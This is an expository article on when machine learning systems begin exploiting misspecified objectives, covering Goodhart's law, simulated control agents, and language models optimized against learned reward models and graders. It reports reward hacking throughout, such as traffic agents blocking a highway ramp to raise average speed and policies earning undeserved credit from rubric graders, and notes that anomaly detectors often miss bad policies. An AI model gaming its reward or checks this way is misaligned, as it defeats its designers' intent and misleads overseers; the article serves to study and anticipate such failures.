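# Capability thresholds at which learners begin exploiting misspecified objectives

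## Proxy objectives, exploitation and the meaning of a threshold

In machine learning, a misspecified objective is a training score that captures only part of what the designer wants. Most objectives are misspecified to some degree, because training requires a number and the qualities people care about are hard to express as one. A learner may do what the designer intended while it is weak, then find a way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose once it is larger or has trained for longer. Researchers have run many experiments to find when this change begins. Their results disagree, partly because they use "capable" and "hacking" to mean several different things.

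### True reward and proxy reward

The *true reward* is what the designer wants, and often nobody measures it during training. The *proxy reward* is the measurable score that the learner trains on instead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a school exam as an example. The teacher wants students to understand the subject, and the exam mark stands in for understanding. For most students the two rise together, but a student under enough pressure to do well can also cheat, which raises the mark without adding understanding.

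Cheating of this kind is called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal. *Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which further optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. A student who gives up reading to drill past papers may reach that stage without cheating. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among several near-synonyms.

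*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offered the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies, or rules for choosing actions, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. But if the robot may also choose its rooms at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies equally.

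Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but that hardly helps a designer predict whether a given learner will hack it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. They argue that any definition needs a cut-off of this sort, because a merely mediocre result is not a hack. The choice of cut-off also matters for thresholds, since a learner whose true reward has fallen from its peak but still exceeds the base policy's is overoptimized but has not yet hacked the proxy by this definition.

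### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with height and basketball.

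In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. A random seven-footer is tall, but probably not as good at basketball as the best player, who is 6′3″. In the *extremal* form, very high values of the proxy occur only in unusual conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller. In the *adversarial* form, other agents learn what the metric is and manipulate it for their own benefit, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

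These forms differ in whether they can produce a threshold at all. Well-behaved noise cannot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which goal and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

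With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The designer gets less true reward than the proxy score indicates, but more optimization never lowers the true reward, so a true reward that rises and then falls must have some other cause. One candidate is noise with more frequent extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

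The extremal form is the more obvious source of sudden change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as a sharp change in behavior as a system is scaled up, and therefore as harder to anticipate than the regressional form. Gao and colleagues suspected that the adversarial form may also involve "phase changes", but thought their own models were too weak to show it.

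### What "more capable" can mean

When people ask whether more capable learners exploit their objectives more, "more capable" can refer to any of five quantities. Model size is the number of adjustable parameters. The amount of optimization is how hard training or selection has pushed toward the proxy. For language models, a common measure is the KL divergence, which is how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point, measured in nats. Training time is the number of steps or examples. Precision of action and observation is how finely the learner can control its actions and how well it can observe. General skill is performance on broad tests unrelated to the proxy.

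*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) separately varied model size, training steps, and the precision of action and observation in simulated control tasks. A *capability threshold* is a level of one of these quantities beyond which exploitation appears, and it is a *phase transition* when behavior changes sharply there. Both terms come from that paper.

Separating these quantities is useful because a threshold in one need not be a threshold in another. When Gao and colleagues optimized two language models of different sizes against the same proxy, true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, so they found a turning point in the amount of optimization but none that depended on size. Even KL divergence is not comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses far more of it than picking the best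 of many sampled answers does.

In the experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models trained on a proxy first got better at judging whether their own answers were correct, then at predicting what the proxy would accept, and then at reasoning about exploits. They began hacking the proxy persistently only after these changes. A test of visible behavior alone would therefore have placed the threshold after the changes that led to the hacking.

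More capable models can also show less hacking on some measures. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures hacking as the gap between scores on tests the agents can see and scores on hidden tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have smaller gaps. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests, so the smaller gaps came from better results on the hidden ones. This shows that the stronger models do the intended work better, but they could also be better at cheating.

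Comparisons between finished models are the hardest to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale from them, partly because the published rates mix different acts, such as fooling a learned reward model and tampering with the environment in which code runs. This caution seems right, because two models from different companies will usually differ in all five quantities and in their training data.

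### A toy example of a sudden switch

A simple example shows how smooth growth in skill can produce a sudden change. Suppose a learner with skill *c*, which runs from 0 to 1, chooses whichever of two policies has the higher proxy reward. The honest policy earns a proxy reward of 0.5 + 0.3*c* and a true reward of 0.6 + 0.3*c*. The exploit takes skill to carry out, so its proxy reward is *c*, but its true reward is always 0.1.

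| Skill *c* | Proxy, honest | Proxy, exploit | Policy chosen | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | honest | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.500 | honest | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.710 | 0.700 | honest | 0.81 |
| 0.72 | 0.716 | 0.720 | exploit | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 | exploit | 0.10 |

The two proxy rewards are equal where 0.5 + 0.3*c* = *c*, which gives *c* = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. At that point true reward drops from about 0.81 to 0.1. Proxy reward is about 0.71 on both sides of the switch, and only its slope changes, from 0.3 to 1. A designer watching the training curve would probably see the faster improvement as a good sign.

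Measuring the true reward of weaker learners would not have helped much, because it climbs steadily up to the switch, and a straight line through those points predicts a true reward of 0.9 at full skill. Inspecting the proxy would not have helped much either. With only these two policies available, the proxy passes Skalse and colleagues' test below 0.71, where both rewards rank the honest policy first, and fails it above 0.71.

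The same problem occurs in a realistic setting. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes language models trained on the verdicts of an automatic checker, starting from the point that expected reward depends only on the total share of answers the checker accepts. If a model goes from 60 percent correct and 5 percent hacked answers to 50 percent correct and 20 percent hacked, its score rises from 65 to 70 even though it has become worse at the task.

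The toy model changes abruptly because its learner switches entirely from one policy to the other. A learner that mixed the two would change gradually, and one that had to find the exploit by chance first would change late. The switch point also depends as much on the proxy as on the learner. If the honest policy had earned 0.7 + 0.3*c*, the exploit would not have matched it until *c* reached 1. Real proxies are sometimes more informative than this one. At the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found, proxy reward rose sharply as true reward fell, although in their test of finer action control it stayed roughly flat.

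Karwowski and colleagues explain why this kind of switching should be expected in larger problems. The behaviors open to a learner form a flat-sided solid, and the best policy for a given reward sits at one of its corners. In an example with two states and two actions, they made the proxy gradually less like the true reward, and at a critical distance the trained policy jumped to a different corner. They then sampled 30,400 combinations of task and proxy from small simulated environments and found that true reward rose and later fell in 19.3 percent of them.

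### Forecasters scored on outcomes

An outcome-scored forecaster is a system trained or selected by scoring its probabilities against what happened. The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

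The score began as a defense against something very like reward hacking. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were tempted into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out what a forecast would do to one's score than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. (The original version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

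Statisticians now call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually believes, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent, 0.25 by reporting 50 percent and 0.30 by reporting 100 percent.

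The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a newspaper predicts a bank run and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecaster can then improve its expected score by choosing the forecast whose publication makes the event easier to predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes this as an incentive to manipulate the world. Does greater capability, in any of its five senses, push forecasters toward that exploit?

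## Simulated control agents of increasing size

The best-known evidence that exploitation begins at a threshold comes from small neural networks that steered cars, set pandemic rules, played a video game and dosed insulin. Pan and colleagues trained each network on a proxy reward inside a simulator. Because the simulator recorded everything, they could also compute the true reward, which the network never received. They made the learners more capable and compared the two rewards.

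### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving and the network controls the rest. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and sets the acceleration of the cars it controls. In the COVID simulator, the network receives test results but not the true number of infections, and each day it tightens, loosens or maintains restrictions. The third environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots at enemies. The fourth models a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the network receives the patient's recent glucose levels and sets the insulin dose.

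Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these tasks, each with one of three kinds of fault. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, such as a traffic reward that penalizes hard acceleration too lightly. An *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A *scope* proxy covers too small an area or period, such as a reward that measures traffic speed only near the merge.

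| Simulator | Kind of fault | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | No | – |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
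| COVID | Misweighting | Penalizes harm to health too lightly | No | – |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalizes shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, sharply in four cases. The researchers wrote the proxies to study misspecification, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Three of the four sharp falls happened in the traffic simulator, so the results also overlap a good deal.

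Network size was the main measure of capability. The researchers widened and deepened two networks together, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The number of parameters grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

The researchers tested each of the other measures in a single setting. To vary the precision of action, they rounded every acceleration command in the traffic simulator to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. True reward fell as they made the step smaller. To vary the quality of observation, they raised the rate of random testing in the COVID simulator, and true reward fell slightly while proxy reward stayed about the same. To vary training time, they used the Riverraid proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. True reward rose with the proxy at first and fell later. The same proxy did no harm when they enlarged the network,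 so a proxy can have a threshold in training time without having one in size.

### What the larger networks did

In the best-known case, the network controls cars that are trying to merge onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the cars on the ramp never completed their commutes.

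Suppose, using invented numbers, that 19 of 20 cars are already on the highway and that letting the last one merge slows all 20 to 18 meters per second. If the last car stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 20 meters per second and the average speed over all 20 cars is 19, so the proxy is higher without the merge. But the average trip takes longer. Over 600 meters, each trip takes about 33 seconds with the merge. Without it, 19 drivers take 30 seconds each, and if the simulation ends after 600 seconds, the stranded car's trip counts as 600, which brings the average to 58.5 seconds.

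Only the larger networks found this exploit, which is a little odd. In the toy switching example, the exploit is worthwhile only once the learner has enough skill to carry it out, but braking does not seem to take much skill. Perhaps a small network struggles to hold a car still in some situations while driving normally in others. Or perhaps some training runs found the exploit by chance, in which case the threshold may be less firm than it looks.

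The COVID case is less clearly a failure, because many people would consider the larger networks' policy good despite its political drawbacks. The proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political consequences. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before an outbreak was obvious, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. True reward fell because it included a penalty for the unrest that such early measures might cause.

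In the glucose case, whether a network counts as hacking its reward depends even more on which objective is treated as the true one. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but made the patient's health the true reward, with a proxy that put too much weight on saving money. Lowering medical risk at high cost, which counts as reward hacking in Pan and colleagues' version, is roughly what the designer wants in this one.

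One of the Riverraid proxies produced the opposite trend. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, a "pacifist" run, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Although players score by shooting things, both rewards rose with network size, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can stay alive without firing a shot, but greater size mostly improved flying.

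### Correlation and detection as warnings

Checking that proxy and true reward are positively correlated does not reliably rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues ran each trained network 30 times and correlated the two rewards across runs. They did the same for versions saved before 1 percent of training was complete. The correlation was usually lower after training but still clearly positive in most of the cases they checked, including ones where reward hacking occurred. The exception was the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

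Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the merge as well, when cars drove as people normally do. The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on whose behavior is measured. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their data contain almost no examples of situations where higher speed doesn't mean a shorter commute. A designer who checks the proxy against ordinary driving will find that it works well but learn little about what a strong optimizer would do with it.

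Pan and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could spot a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one. Their detectors measured how much the two policies differed in their choice of actions. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

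These scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 labeled policies. With five good policies and five bad ones, there are 25 pairs to rank, so one misranked pair changes the score by four points. Still, there is good reason to expect this type of detector to perform poorly. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than a safe one, yet leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Small differences in each dose add up over time, and a detector that compares only the doses can miss their combined effect.

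### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why a proxy that helps at first can later do harm. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. These frequencies are the policy's coordinates, and the coordinates of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. They measure the mismatch between the proxy and the true reward by the angle between their two directions.

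If training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, its path is at first a straight line along the proxy's direction. True reward rises as well if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, which marks the limit of what any policy can do. It then follows the direction along that face that raises the proxy fastest, which may lead away from the true goal. The path bends again at every later face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction as training goes on, and the risk that it turns against the true goal grows.

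This leads to a rule for when to stop. The designer does not know the true reward but may be willing to assume that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step from one policy to another is safe for every true reward within that angle exactly when

proxy gain ÷ distance moved ≥ sin θ × the rate of gain when no face is in the way

Training should stop before the first step that fails this test. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, sin θ is one half, so training should stop once the proxy is improving at less than half its initial rate. At exactly half, the path has turned 60 degrees away from the proxy. The least favorable true reward is 30 degrees from the proxy on the opposite side, which puts it 90 degrees from the path, so a further step neither raises nor lowers it.

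The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the assumed angle θ of the proxy. Otherwise, stopping by this rule may be no better than not stopping at all. In the small simulated environments where Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule, it prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. Because the rule has to protect against every possible true reward within the angle, it often stops training that would have kept improving the actual one. It also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is hard to obtain in a large environment.

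The theory shows how true reward can start to fall as optimization increases, but it does not establish that this must happen. It also does not predict a threshold at which true reward drops suddenly, because true reward changes slope at each face along the path but never jumps. Most of the falls in the experiments were small, and larger ones were progressively rarer. The peak in true reward tended to come later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The number of situations in an environment had no significant effect on the size of the fall.

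The theory also concerns the amount of optimization, whereas Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size. Karwowski and colleagues used no neural networks. They computed policies directly and adjusted how strongly each one favored the proxy. In their theory, the solid stays the same while the learner moves through it. A larger network probably changes the solid itself, because it can represent behavior that a smaller one cannot. If that adds a distant corner with a high proxy reward, the learner might jump there, which would look much like the highway merge. Karwowski and colleagues did not prove this extension of their theory.

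### Whether the sharp drops are real

Pan and colleagues identified phase transitions by a steep drop in the curve and a visible change in behavior, but they set no numerical cut-off for "sharp". A year later, a dispute about language models raised doubts about such sudden changes in general. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and that appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models' answers.

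Schaeffer and colleagues' main example is arithmetic. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time will get 3 percent of answers right. At 80 percent per digit it will get 33 percent, and at 95 percent it will get 77 percent. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the average falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, with no leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in roughly this way, the jumps disappeared. Using more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92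 percent of the claimed emergent abilities.

This objection does not apply directly to the simulators, where the true reward is usually an average over cars, days or doses. But an average can still exaggerate a change. Commute time is distance divided by speed, so it rises steeply as speed approaches zero. If four networks of increasing size drove along a 300-meter ramp at 10, 7, 4 and 1 meters per second, speed would fall in even steps, but the trip would take 30, 43, 75 and 300 seconds. A plot of commute time alone would show a sharp drop in true reward at the largest size.

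The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the highway merge result, because merging and stopping are different behaviors. Passengers stuck on the ramp are also harmed whichever measure a researcher uses. The choice matters more for prediction. If the ramp cars slowed down gradually as networks grew, a designer who tracked their speed could have seen the problem coming, even though the commute times gave no sign of it. The proxy and true reward curves are not enough to determine whether such a warning was available.

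Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in language models' performance disappeared under the Brier score. A later study, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), also used the Brier score but found the opposite on two multiple-choice exams. Performance stayed flat until the model's loss, its average error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain level, and then it improved. One difference is that this study plotted performance against loss, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it against the number of parameters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but still reports abrupt changes. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others in place. *Agentic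 Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

The reply most relevant to the simulators is that chance can affect whether a skill seems to appear suddenly. Two training runs with the same data and network size can end differently because each starts from different random numbers, set by a "seed". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on counting and addition, using hundreds of seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results fell into two separate groups, depending on whether the model had learned the skill. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

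Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they switched to a continuous measure, so the scoring method did not cause the split. They found a similar split in larger models. They reset the last layers of models from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, to random values and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model either failed to answer in the required format or scored at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently answered in the required format.

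The addition task also had a true threshold, a size below which no model succeeded with any seed. Just above that size, some runs suddenly did very well, although most still failed. The typical run succeeded only at a considerably larger size. If reward hacking works the same way, an exploit could become possible at a size well below the one where a researcher with one run per size first sees it.

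This matters because Pan and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used, and single runs can make a gradual rise in hacking look like a sudden switch. Suppose the probability of hacking at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and a researcher trains one network at each size. The chance of a clean switch, with no hacking up to some size and hacking at every larger size, is about 57 percent. If the researcher repeated the experiment, the switch could appear at a different size. More seeds would reveal the steady rise, and more closely spaced sizes would help locate it.

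### Attempts to repeat the result

Later work has reproduced the exploits themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators with five seeds each. The table gives the median true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitates human driving.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
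|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy did far more harm than differences between seeds could explain. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the fall was about 55, while the standard deviation across seeds was 3.53. The traffic networks again blocked the ramp. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which reuses these simulators, describes the same behavior.

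Neither of these studies tests the threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues varied how strongly training penalized departures from the base policy, but not the size of the network. With a well-chosen penalty, the traffic networks scored −1.15, better than the base policy, while still training on the faulty proxy. So the amount of optimization clearly matters in these simulators, and that result rests on more than one run. The claim about size is weaker, because nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original comparison with several seeds at each size, and in language models Gao and colleagues found a turning point that hardly depended on the size of the policy. A repeat would need perhaps ten seeds at each of a dozen closely spaced sizes and a record of the ramp cars' speeds, which is probably feasible for networks this small.

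## Language models optimized against learned reward models

Developers can't ask a person to grade every answer a language model gives during training, so they train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers then train the language model, or policy, to raise this score, which is a proxy reward for what people want. Gao and colleagues found that as a policy raised the proxy reward, the true reward rose to a peak and then declined. Two short formulas predicted the true reward's course well.

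### A large model in place of human judges

Locating the peak requires many measurements of the true reward, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's earlier work on human preferences. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as better. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

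The policies were GPT-3 language models first trained to imitate answers written by people. The researchers optimized them against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output, with no change to the policy itself. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the policy's parameters to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

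One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples and a small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably choose the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect proxy too. The experiments measure how far a policy departs from the gold model's scores and don't capture any additional gap between those scores and human judgment.

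Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Where the true reward peaks

In the formulas, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations, and "log" is the natural logarithm.

Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

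Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α sets how quickly the true reward improves, and β sets how quickly that improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Under best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward, *d*(α − β*d*), peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at *d* = 5, or 25 nats.

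The number of samples determines the divergence:

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.91 nats. The table applies the invented coefficients to several values of *n*.

| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
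| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | about 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, which is impractical. Best-of-n is a weak optimizer because each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then extended the experiment to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

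The expression for the divergence can overstate how far the policy has moved, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. For example, if a policy answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time, its output can diverge by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The expression is much closer to the true divergence for long answers that rarely repeat.

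For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

*d* = exp(α/β − 1)

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, where the gain is 1.36. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 7.39, or about 55 nats. The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to *d* = 4.48, or 20 nats, and raises the gain there to 1.79. The formula probably fails for very small amounts of training, since its slope becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero.

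Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing the model's KL divergence from its initial version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the true reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and a well-chosen penalty did help in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator.

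### A stronger reward model and a stronger policy

"A more capable model" could mean a better reward model or a better policy, and the two have very different effects. When Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and enlarged the proxy reward model, the true reward peaked higher and began to decline later. The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted every proxy, and only β decreased as the proxy grew.

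Training the proxy on more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which suggests a threshold. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement. This threshold is in learning the proxy, and crossing it reduces overoptimization.

Policy size hardly moved the peak in a comparison of 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same as the smaller policy's. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. A much larger proxy gave similar results.

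Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better model of how people write answers. Optimization then shifts probability toward answers that score well on the proxy, about as strongly at either size. This finding counts against the idea that more capable policies are more prone to exploit their rewards, but it comes from only two policy sizes.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A grading model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger reference models, not used in training, checked the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected.

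With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The reference models rated the larger policies' answers higher, but those policies gained undeserved credit at a similar rate.

Changing the grader had a far larger effect. GPT-OSS-120B matched the reference models' judgments on 92 percent of medical criteria, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o-mini. When it graded the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share of undeserved credit stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested this policy on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench. When the policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B it kept essentially all of its gain.

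The best evidence that policy size does matter comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. In the version where the training judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, gold ratings peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and about step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller policies.

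The largest policy seems to have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the peaks are measured in training steps, and it may just have changed more with each step. The records of KL divergence are not good enough to check this. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. When the judge gave verdicts without reasoning, larger policies did better and showed no such early decline. The results also aren't averaged over repeated runs, so I would give the early peak less weight than the agreement between the other two studies.

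### When the policy is its own reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), they train the policy directly on preference comparisons. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, although both probabilities often fall. The ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model acts as an implicit reward, so the same network serves as both the policy and the proxy reward.

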